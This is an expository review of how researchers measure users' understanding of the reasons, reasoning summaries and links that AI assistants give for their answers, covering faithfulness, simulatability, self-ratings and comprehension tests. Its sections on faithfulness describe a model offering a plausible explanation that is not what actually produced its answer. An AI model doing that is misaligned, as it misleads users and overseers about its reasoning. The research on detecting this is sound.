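# Testing whether users understand the stated basis of an AI assistant's answers

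## What an assistant's stated basis is, and what understanding it means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give some account of what their answers rest on, such as a reason, a summary of the model's reasoning, or a link to a web page. That account is the answer's stated basis. To find out whether ordinary people understand it, researchers can ask them how well they understood, set them questions about the explanation, or have them predict what the assistant will answer next. These methods can give different results for the same person because "understanding" can mean more than one thing.

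Suppose someone packing for a flight asks an assistant whether a power bank can go in a checked suitcase. The assistant says no, it has to go in the cabin, because lithium batteries can catch fire and the crew cannot reach a fire in the hold. It also links to an aviation authority's page on batteries in luggage.

### The forms a stated basis takes

The fire risk is a reason inside the answer. The model wrote it in the same stretch of text as the "no", but after it, so the model had already given its answer when it wrote the explanation. Many current models, though, work through a problem in text before they write anything the user sees. The literature calls this earlier text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Displayed reasoning is that text, or a summary of it, which the product shows alongside the answer. The traveller can also type "why?" and get an explanation on request, which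 the model generates as new text with its own answer already in the conversation.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use "self-explanation" for explanations that a language model generates for its own outputs, including both chain-of-thought text and explanations in ordinary prose. The term fits only when the model that answered also wrote the explanation, which is often not the case with displayed reasoning.

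Unlike a reason, which states its content, a link only points to it, so a traveller who never opens the page learns little more than that the page exists. The link also doesn't show whether the answer came from the page or whether the page merely supports an answer the model would have given anyway.

### What current products show

Anyone who opens a panel of displayed reasoning might expect to read the reasoning. With the main commercial assistants they mostly read a summary.

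According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the Claude app shows an expandable section labelled "Thinking" above the response, which users can click to read a summary of the thought process. Anthropic recommends reading it to verify how Claude reached its conclusion. The text sometimes breaks off with a notice that the rest is not available, because the company's safety systems have flagged something in the reasoning as a possible risk of harm or misuse.

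Anthropic is more direct with developers, who reach the model through its API (the interface that lets other companies build products on it). Anthropic's *Thinking* states that developers never see the raw chain of thought and that no setting returns it. A different model from the one that answered writes the summary, so the text in the panel is one model's description of another model's reasoning. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the key ideas, but neither users nor outside testers can check this, because the full text leaves the company only in encrypted form. On the newer models, the API also omits the summary unless the developer asks for it, so a product that runs on Claude may show its users no reasoning at all. Several recent models may also refuse if a user asks them to include their internal reasoning in the response.

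OpenAI likewise keeps the raw reasoning back in its API and offers developers an optional summary. The company's reason is safety, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Its documentation includes a sample that is worth a close look. The question is what the capital of France is, and the answer is one short sentence. The summary that accompanies it runs to four sentences, and only one clause, that this is a well-known fact, has any bearing on why the answer is Paris. The rest is about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. A user could follow every word of this and learn next to nothing about what the answer rests on. (It is a trivial question, and a harder one would presumably give the summary more to work with.)

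Google similarly describes the "thought summaries" in its Gemini API, which developers can switch on, as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. OpenAI and Google wrote these documents for developers, so they establish what a product can show, not what every ChatGPT or Gemini screen shows. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also treat summaries as what users of all three companies' models see.

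People can see the raw reasoning of some other models. Palod and colleagues note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gives access to its full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a convention for its downloadable gpt-oss models, in which the response includes the raw chain of thought unless the developer excludes it.

Companies have also changed how they display reasoning. Anthropic made the thought process visible when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models. After DeepSeek-R1 came out with its reasoning visible, OpenAI revised the summary it showed for o3-mini to make it easier to follow, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. Findings about "displayed reasoning" therefore need a date and a product, because the term has covered quite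 different texts.

### What there is to understand

The traveller with the power bank may understand what the explanation says, which is that lithium batteries can burn and nobody can reach the hold in flight. The traveller may also understand how the assistant will answer related questions, such as one about a laptop or a spare camera battery. Or the traveller may understand whether this particular answer is a good enough reason to move the power bank to the cabin bag. A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the other two, so they are not stages of one process in which a person reads the reason, grasps how the assistant works and so knows when to believe it.

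A careful reader can restate the fire argument accurately and still wrongly predict how the assistant will answer a related question. She might predict that it will answer no for a laptop, which also has a lithium battery, when it would answer yes, provided the laptop is off. She also can't tell from the argument whether the power-bank answer is right, since the argument would sound just as good if the authority had relaxed its rule last month.

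A man who consults the assistant before every trip doesn't read the reasons it gives. After a dozen such questions, he has noticed that it answers no for loose batteries and yes for devices with the battery inside. He correctly predicts its answers about the laptop and the camera battery, but he could not say what the explanation was. His predictions would be just as accurate if the assistant were wrong about the rules of air travel, because he has learned only the pattern in its answers.

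A traveller in a hurry opens the link, sees that the line on power banks matches the answer, and closes the page. The traveller is right to accept the answer, but doesn't know the stated reason for it or how the assistant would answer a question about a laptop.

So whoever designs a test has to specify which of these it measures. The careful reader would pass a question about fires in the hold but fail one about the laptop, while the frequent flyer would fail the first and pass the second.

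### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

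In the luggage example, suppose the model answered no because the authority's page lists power banks as cabin-only, and added the fire argument because such arguments often accompany such rules. The argument is then plausible but unfaithful. It may also be true of aircraft, which makes it hard to notice that it wasn't the model's reason. If the page has a separate line permitting laptops, the "yes" on the laptop is no longer strange. The careful reader went wrong by assuming that the stated reason was the one that produced the answer. She would pass a test scored against the text but fail one scored against what the model does.

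Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can also give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it got there. Such an explanation is useful because a reader may spot the error in it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human judgement measures plausibility, both when users rate the text and when they rate their own understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but not faithful the worst combination. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Anthropic's advice to read the thinking summary as a check on how Claude reached its conclusion assumes that the summary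 is faithful, which users cannot establish by reading it.

Better decisions by users do not establish that the stated basis is accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The example is deliberately extreme, but false explanations can help people judge which outputs to accept if there is some correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right.

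Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses something. A method may be faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another. Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning or invented content in it. Plausibility scores from specialists therefore cannot replace scores from ordinary users, or vice versa.

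### Simulatability, and where the measures came from

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. This is what the frequent flyer has. The standard tasks go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is true. This matters because an airline's check-in clerk who knows the baggage rules can predict a mostly accurate assistant's answers rather well without using its explanations. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change in the input to get a different one. For example, the person might say what the traveller would have to ask about instead for the assistant to answer yes. Later researchers also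 use "counterfactual" for a changed question whose answer the person predicts. For an assistant, "follow-up question" is a plainer name for this.

How far simulatability is a separate property is debatable. Jacovi and Goldberg place forward simulation among the tests of faithfulness, on the principle that an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's cannot be faithful to it. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They are partly right, since a faithful explanation should help with prediction. But the frequent flyer predicts well with no explanation, and a confused reader can predict badly from a faithful one. A prediction score depends on the reader, the explanation and what the reader already knew, so an experiment has to be designed to separate their effects.

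Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that research on interpretable models had no agreed standard of evidence and that much of it relied on "you'll know it when you see it", so they proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and in what task. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do, including the simulation tasks and a simpler one in which people see two explanations and pick the better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal proxy, such as how few features a model uses. In the same period DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI. It aimed at systems whose users could understand the reasoning and decide on that basis whether to trust it. This goal combines two things that the luggage example separates.

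Palod and colleagues describe the explanation methods of that time as serving task-specific systems that were expert in a single domain. Many of these systems were classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few categories. The people involved were often specialists. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) describes one project, a visual tool for debugging two-way classifiers, whose developers worked closely with a hospital's medical team and management. The scheme included lay participants from the start, but by 2018 few studies had tested explanations on human subjects.

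A prediction of a classifier's output is easy to mark, because the model outputs one label and the person either named it or did not. An assistant writes free text, and as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, the same model can give different outputs to an identical input on different runs. If a traveller predicts "no, unless the airline agrees" and the assistant answers "only in the cabin", somebody has to decide whether that counts as a match. The readers also differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the explanation people need to vary with their expertise and available time, from a scientist with hours to spare to a clinician at a bedside. A traveller who is packing has about as little time as the clinician and no specialist training.

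## Asking users how well they understood

The quickest way to find out whether the traveller understood the argument about fires in the hold is to ask her. Researchers usually show people a statement about the explanation and record how much they agree with it. This measures subjective comprehension, or how well people say they understood. Several groups have compared these ratings with what the same people could do, and the two often don't match.

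### Single items, scales and confidence ratings

Researchers can measure how well users think they understood by asking them to rate a single statement. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) asked people how much they agreed with "I understand the admission algorithm", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked about one output at a time, using the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" and a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers then compare the average ratings of groups that saw different explanations.

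The wording of the question matters because people easily confuse knowing how to operate a thing with knowing how its parts produce what it does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Similarly, a user who agrees that she understands how an assistant works may mean only that she knows how to ask it questions.

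One remedy is to tell people what the ratings mean. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, did this for a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. On their seven-point scale, a 1 meant participants could name the facts about a borrower that the model used. A 4 meant they knew which of those facts had more influence, and a 7 meant they also knew how particular values affected the prediction and how they might interact. Participants also predicted the model's output in test questions and rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5, so these ratings applied to a test question rather than to an explanation.

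In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote a longer questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate eight statements on a five-point scale from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly", giving a total between 8 and 40. The first statement is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". The others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, whether it tells users how to use the tool and is useful to their goals, and whether it shows how accurate the tool is and when to trust it.

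Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Yet only the first of the eight items on their scale is about understanding. A user who strongly disagreed with that item and strongly agreed with the rest would score 36 out of 40. Studies of comprehension that use the scale should therefore report the first item separately.

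The evidence for the scale is also limited, despite its popularity. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 practitioners judge whether the draft items were essential, and they report good internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where values near 1 mean that answers to the different items go together). They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Since 42.75 is above the final scale's maximum, the volunteers presumably filled in a longer draft. They also only rated the explanations, and a high rating doesn't show that anyone learned how cruise control works.

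Consistency between items isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios on separate qualities such as completeness, feasibility and trust, and most of the ratings rose and fell with overall satisfaction. This could be because good explanations are good in every respect, or because people form one general impression and repeat it in each rating.

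A rating can legitimately measure how well users feel they understood. If a traveller says that an explanation seemed clear to her, nobody is in a better position to know. But researchers make a mistake when they report that feeling as comprehension.

### Explanations with nothing in them

One way to test a rating is to give people explanations that contain no information and see whether the rating drops. Psychologists call these explanations placebic, after placebos. The term goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience to them was small. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a system that recommended healthy choices and found that they raised users' trust as much as real ones did.

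*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which summarises both of those studies, reports a larger experiment that also included a test. In it, 189 Americans recruited online worked out the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In a practice round of ten cases, everyone chose ages and then saw the right ones. A third of the participants got nothing more. Another third also got an empty explanation from an AI agent, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The last third got a useful one, for example that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

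People who read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who read empty ones and 2.87 for those who read none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. But these two groups were almost equally satisfied with the agent. An equivalence test put the difference in satisfaction within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was only just significant (p = .048).

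This is a good demonstration, but it is narrower than it sounds. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction with the agent by averaging ratings of three statements, two of which were about enjoyment (for example, "I enjoyed the AI agent"). The statement closest to subjective comprehension, that the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better", was part of a separate measure called explanatory power. The results for that measure were inconclusive, showing neither a difference between the groups nor equivalence. People who rated explanatory power higher also made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.32 with error), while satisfaction with the agent had no reliable relation to error.

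So people may be able to tell an empty explanation from a useful one, but the experiment shows that asking whether they liked the agent won't reveal the difference. Even the correlation for explanatory power should be interpreted cautiously, because participants saw their errors and bonus payments after each test case and filled in the questionnaire last. Some may have inferred from a good score that the explanations had helped.

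### Ratings that miss real differences

Cheng and colleagues had 199 online participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, study a program that sorted applicants to a master's course into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. They asked participants directly whether they understood the program, and also gave them a twelve-question quiz, with questions such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. For some questions, the researchers hid the names of the attributes, because anyone can guess, without understanding the program, that a higher grade average helps.

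A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered. On average, they got 4.6 of the twelve questions right and still rated their understanding at 4.7 out of 7, above the midpoint. People who could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed answered about two more questions correctly than people who could only browse fixed examples, and they also rated their understanding half a point higher.

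People who saw a chart of how the algorithm weighted and added up the attributes answered about one more question correctly than those who didn't, but their ratings of their own understanding weren't reliably higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was, so they felt less sure even though they knew more. Ratings can therefore understate, as well as overstate, how much an explanation improved understanding.

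People with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but scored no better on the quiz, while people with a bachelor's degree scored better without rating themselves higher. A company that compared ratings from its technical and non-technical users could easily conclude that the non-technical users understood an explanation less well, even if both groups understood it equally well.

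Buçinca and colleagues compared users' ratings of their own understanding with the decisions they made. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI. In one half of the session the AI justified its advice with four photographs of similar plates, and in the other half with a list of ingredients it had recognised. The 65 people who saw these explanations said they understood both kinds equally well. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs of similar plates and 48% with the ingredient lists. They also trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists, and most preferred that version.

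People can catch an AI's error without understanding its explanation. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of fries made the mistake obvious at a glance. People may have understood the two kinds of explanation equally well, so the study is stronger evidence that ratings don't predict good decisions than that they measure comprehension poorly.

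A second experiment, with 183 other people, is perhaps a bigger problem for anyone who relies on ratings. These participants saw much the same plates and explanations, but had to predict what the AI would decide. They were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation (64%), but this time they preferred the AI that showed photographs and trusted it more. Buçinca and colleagues think the task made the difference. People who must predict the AI's decision have to study its explanations, so they favour the kind that takes less effort, whereas people judging the food can skip the explanation and accept the advice. If that is right, ratings from a laboratory task that forces people to read closely may not apply to a traveller who is packing.

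### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they actually can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

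The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Chromik and colleagues summarise four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil gave for this, and all four fit the stated basis of an assistant's answer fairly well. First, people overestimate how much they will be able to reconstruct of what they have seen, and the argument about the power bank seems easy while it is still on the screen. Second, they mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together, so the words "lithium", "fire" and "hold" can feel like an explanation by themselves. Third, people know at once whether they can name a capital, but it is unclear what a complete understanding of a mechanism would include. Fourth, people seldom have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom find out that they can't.

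According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding just after someone has explained something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to AI answers will increase this overestimation, though that is an essayist's expectation, not an experimental result.

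Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants saw a table of loan requests that gave the model's predicted risk of default for each and used coloured cells to mark which facts had pushed the risk up or down. They explored the table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, took an eight-question test in which they predicted its outputs, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding after every stage. Forty people did this over a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online alone.

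Both groups did better than chance in the test, but not by much. Guessing would give an average of 1.86 right answers out of eight; the moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. After seeing the model's predictions with no explanation, the online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7. This rose to 4.75 when they saw the coloured cells. The rating changed little when they wrote their account (4.61) or took the test (4.63), but when they saw their scores it fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation.

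The moderated group's ratings fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write their account. This is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil found, since nobody had yet told these people that they were wrong. The fall in the online group's ratings is less informative, because almost anyone would lower a rating on learning that they had got three questions out of eight right. It is more interesting that answering the questions didn't lower their ratings. People who use an assistant at home don't get a mark, so they may never have a reason to revise a mistaken sense that they understood.

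### Two ways to measure the gap

Reading researchers have a more exact way to compare how well people think they understood with how well they actually did. They ask people to read several texts, predict how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. They calculate each reader's correlation between predictions and test scores. It is +1 if the scores rise in exact proportion to the predictions, and around 0 if the predictions carry no information. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer's (2020) meta-analysis of decades of such studies, *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, found an average correlation of +0.24. This means readers have only a weak sense of which texts they understood. The participants were reading to learn, so the figure could be different for people skimming an assistant's reasons.

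This correlation measures something that a simple comparison of averages misses. The comparison of averages is usually called overconfidence:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{mean accuracy}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben each read five explanations from an assistant. After each one, they predict what percentage of questions about it they will get right, and then they answer five questions. The figures are invented, and both readers get the same scores to keep the example simple.

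| Explanation (invented data) | Score, both readers | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power bank in a suitcase | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Refund on a train ticket | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Descaling a kettle | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Dose of a painkiller | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Tax on a second job | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean | 52% | 80% | 52% |

Ana's overconfidence is 80 − 52 = 28 percentage points. Ben's is 52 − 52 = 0, so by this measure his self-assessment is perfectly accurate.

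For the correlation, take each confidence rating $c_i$ and each score $s_i$ and subtract that reader's means, $\bar c$ and $\bar s$:

$$r = \frac{\sum (c_i - \bar c)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (c_i - \bar c)^2 \, \sum (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

For Ana this comes to 1400 / √(1000 × 2080), or about 0.97. For Ben it is −320 / √(280 × 2080), or about −0.42. Ana overestimates her understanding of every explanation, but she knows that the tax explanation is the one to read again. Ben's average estimate is exactly right, but he is as confident about the tax explanation, which he understood least, as he is about any other.

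Overconfidence only makes sense if confidence and accuracy are on the same scale, so you can't subtract a quiz score from a 5 on a seven-point agreement item. It also depends on how hard the test is. If the researcher had written easier questions and Ana had scored 80% on average, her overconfidence would have disappeared without any change in how she judges herself. The correlation avoids both problems, but it is undefined for someone who gives the same rating every time, and with only five explanations, one lucky guess can change it a lot. Researchers therefore average it over many readers.

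The correlation also has to be calculated within each person. Shymanski and colleagues report a correlation between people, which shows whether those who rated the explanations highly tended to do better than those who didn't. Someone using an assistant needs to know which explanations she has failed to understand.

### Why researchers still collect ratings

A single question asking users to rate their understanding takes a few seconds to answer and works for any explanation, whereas a comprehension test needs new questions for each explanation and someone to decide which answers are correct.

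Users' ratings can also reveal confusion. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Isaac Lage and colleagues in which people were less satisfied with explanations as the explanations became more complex. If ratings fall after a company rewrites its reasoning summaries, the new text is probably harder to follow. The drop is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that users learned less, given what Cheng and colleagues found with their chart. Buçinca and colleagues criticize subjective measures but still want them used alongside performance measures.

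Finally, what people believe about their own understanding affects what they do next, even when they are wrong. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* cites experiments in which people who judged their own learning more accurately also made better choices about what to study again. An assistant's users make a similar choice when they decide whether to read on. A traveller who feels she has understood closes the app, while one who doesn't may type "why?" or open the link. To predict which a user will do, a researcher should ask for the rating straight after the explanation, before any test question gives the user a reason to doubt her understanding.

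## Asking questions about what the explanation says and which steps mattered

A high rating doesn't show that the traveller understood the argument about fires in the hold. A comprehension test, in which users do a task with scorable answers, can give better evidence of understanding. In the simplest version, researchers ask users about the explanation they have just read. They score the responses against an answer key, which is usually based on the content of the explanation but can also be based on how the model behaves in experiments.

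### Five kinds of question about one answer

Suppose the assistant gives the traveller a slightly longer answer this time:

> No, it has to go in the cabin. Lithium batteries can catch fire, and the crew can't reach a fire in the hold. The airline has to approve any battery rated above 100 watt-hours. Yours is rated at 74, so you don't need to ask.

A researcher could ask her any of these questions, which run roughly from easy to hard.

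| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Above what rating does the airline have to approve a battery? | 100 watt-hours |
| Paraphrase | Does the answer say that fires are more likely in the hold, or harder to deal with there? | Harder to deal with |
| Applying a stated criterion | A friend's power bank is rated at 120 watt-hours. Does she need the airline's approval? | Yes |
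| Spotting what the explanation leaves open | True, false or can't tell: the airline will approve a 200 watt-hour power bank if you ask. | Can't tell |
| Identifying which step supports which | Suppose the crew could reach a fire in the hold. Which statement would lose its support? | That the power bank has to go in the cabin |

If the answer is still on the screen, the recall question only tests whether the user can find a number. She can't answer the paraphrase question just by matching words, because both options mention fires and the hold.

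The friend's battery appears nowhere in the answer, so the traveller has to take the rule from the text and use it. The key is still the text, so "yes" is correct even if the assistant would tell the friend something different. (Predicting what it would tell her is a separate test.)

People who take "the airline has to approve it" to mean "the airline will approve it" get the question about the 200 watt-hour power bank wrong. Someone who knows that airlines generally refuse batteries of that size can also get it wrong. She would answer "false", which is reasonable given what she knows about air travel but incorrect according to the answer key, so the instructions should tell people to go only by the explanation.

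The last question is about how the argument fits together. If the crew could reach the hold, the 100 watt-hour rule would stay the same, but the traveller would have no reason to move the power bank. This is easy to see in a four-sentence answer but much harder in a long piece of displayed reasoning, where the researcher may also be unsure of the correct answer.

### What people could have answered anyway

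Some travellers know about the 100 watt-hour limit before they ask. Their correct answers don't show that they understood the explanation, so a study needs a control group that answers the same questions without seeing the explanation. This group should see the traveller's question and the assistant's verdict, "No, it has to go in the cabin", but none of the reasons. If the group doesn't see the verdict either, the comparison mixes the effect of the reasons with the effect of the verdict. Cheng and colleagues used a similar control group for their admissions quiz.

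People also get questions right by luck. The usual correction for guessing assumes that they either know an answer or pick an option at random. If someone knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from $m$ options, the proportion she can expect to get right is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

If readers of the explanation get 85% of a set of four-option questions right, their corrected score is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 80%.

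This removes luck but leaves in whatever people already knew. To take out both, replace the chance rate with the control group's proportion correct, $p_0$:

$$\text{share learned} = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

If the control group got 70% right, this gives (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 50%. The explanation supplied half of what readers would otherwise have got wrong, which is a good deal less impressive than 80%. (The figures are invented.)

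Either formula can produce a negative number, which means that something drew people towards the wrong answers. For questions about what an explanation leaves open, the cause may be the explanation itself, because people who read it can read too much into it. People in the control group, who have seen no reasons, can honestly choose "can't tell" and be correct.

### Reading too much into a clear explanation

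Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how often this happens. They recruited 200 people in the UK and showed them explanations from an imaginary home health system, which used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to class someone as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

- the structure of the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree
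- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model
- a map of how the prediction for one person changed as two of the measurements varied
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For the bar chart, one statement was that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose was the most important. The other was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart doesn't show whether this is true, because it shows how much each measurement matters but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

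With all four kinds of explanation, people did better on statements the explanation settled than on statements it left open. They understood the bar chart and the map best, but also over-interpreted them most. People who were right about settled statements were more confident than those who were wrong, but people who over-interpreted open statements were also more confident than those who didn't, so confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had understood an explanation or over-interpreted it.

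Xuan and colleagues used simple models whose workings anyone can inspect, so the explanations were accurate by construction and the misreadings did not come from errors in them. The careful reader who took the fire argument to cover laptops made much the same mistake by treating a reason for one answer as a rule about all of them.

The link between clarity and over-interpretation is less certain. Someone who doesn't understand an equation may choose "cannot infer" for both statements, which is wrong for the first but correct for the second. A confusing explanation could therefore look less misleading even if nobody recognised its limits. Participants also judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the difference between a bar chart and an equation may come from the particular statements used. A researcher who adapts this design for an assistant should write several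 statements of each kind and report the two scores together.

### Questions about longer reasoning

A reasoning model's trace can contain false starts and repeated checks, and it isn't obvious what a reader should take from it. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had to decide this in *ReTrace*, when they built two interactive displays for reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Both displays divide the trace into labelled phases with summaries, and readers can open a phase to see the original text. Eighteen people recruited through a university mailing list each read three traces, one in each display and one as plain text. The traces covered an arithmetic problem, a reading passage and a logic puzzle.

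Participants summarised the model's main strategy, identified the step at which it became confident, said whether and how it checked its work, estimated what share of the reasoning was checking, and named any steps they thought redundant. Two researchers scored the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which display each participant had used. The median score was 1.5 with either display and 1 with plain text. With the displays, participants also named more of the model's ways of checking (a median of three, compared with two for plain text), but they were no more likely to notice that it checked its work at all.

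The biggest difference was in the estimates of how much of the reasoning was devoted to checking. Readers of the plain text were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points, and users of the displays by 0.3. But the displays showed this share on the screen, as Felder and colleagues acknowledge, so the question tested whether people could read off a number. That number depended on how another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had labeled the steps. A reader of the plain text who classified the steps differently as solving or checking would presumably have lost marks.

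The question about confidence had a similar problem. Eleven of the 18 answered correctly with plain text, compared with 13 using one display and eight using the other. Four people who used the displays pointed to a much earlier step, in the phase where the model first solved the problem. One participant argued that in all three tasks the model had already solved the problem by then and that the rest was re-evaluation. That reading of the trace is sensible, but it didn't match the answer key.

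The study also had no group that answered without seeing a trace. Felder and colleagues asked whether the model's final answer was correct, and in each condition 16 or 17 of the 18 were right. One problem was to add 48 and half of 48, so people could judge the answer without reading any reasoning.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logical problems in all six formats and kept 27 that it got right every time. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, each worked on three problems and saw each of those problems in all six formats.

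For the first problem, participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer and the step that introduced an important supporting fact. Lim and colleagues didn't mark these choices right or wrong, because they found it hard to define the correct dependencies unambiguously. Instead, they measured how much participants agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone chooses the same step and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the step that led to the answer and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. The 0.48 was for the direct answer, where people probably had the least to disagree about.

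For the second problem, the researchers planted one error in some of the traces and asked people where it was. The researchers knew where they had put each error, so they had an exact answer key.

| Format | Overall favourite of | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
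| Majority result of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check better with plain steps. The table supports the second claim more than the first. A plan got the most votes for favourite format, but its lead over plain steps was only 13 to 11, which is hardly a preference. People also located the error far less often with a plan. Ratings of how easy each piece of reasoning was to understand matched how well people checked better than the votes did, with plain steps getting the highest average (4.12 out of 5).

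The false-alarm rates are less reliable. Each person saw each format once in this task, with or without an error. If about half of those traces were correct, the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is roughly two false alarms versus five. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so the rates for locating errors don't all cover the same problems. Each participant also saw one problem six times, and by the later versions would have known roughly what the working should look like.

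As in Buçinca and colleagues' food task, people could also find the error without understanding the explanation, in this case by checking the sums.

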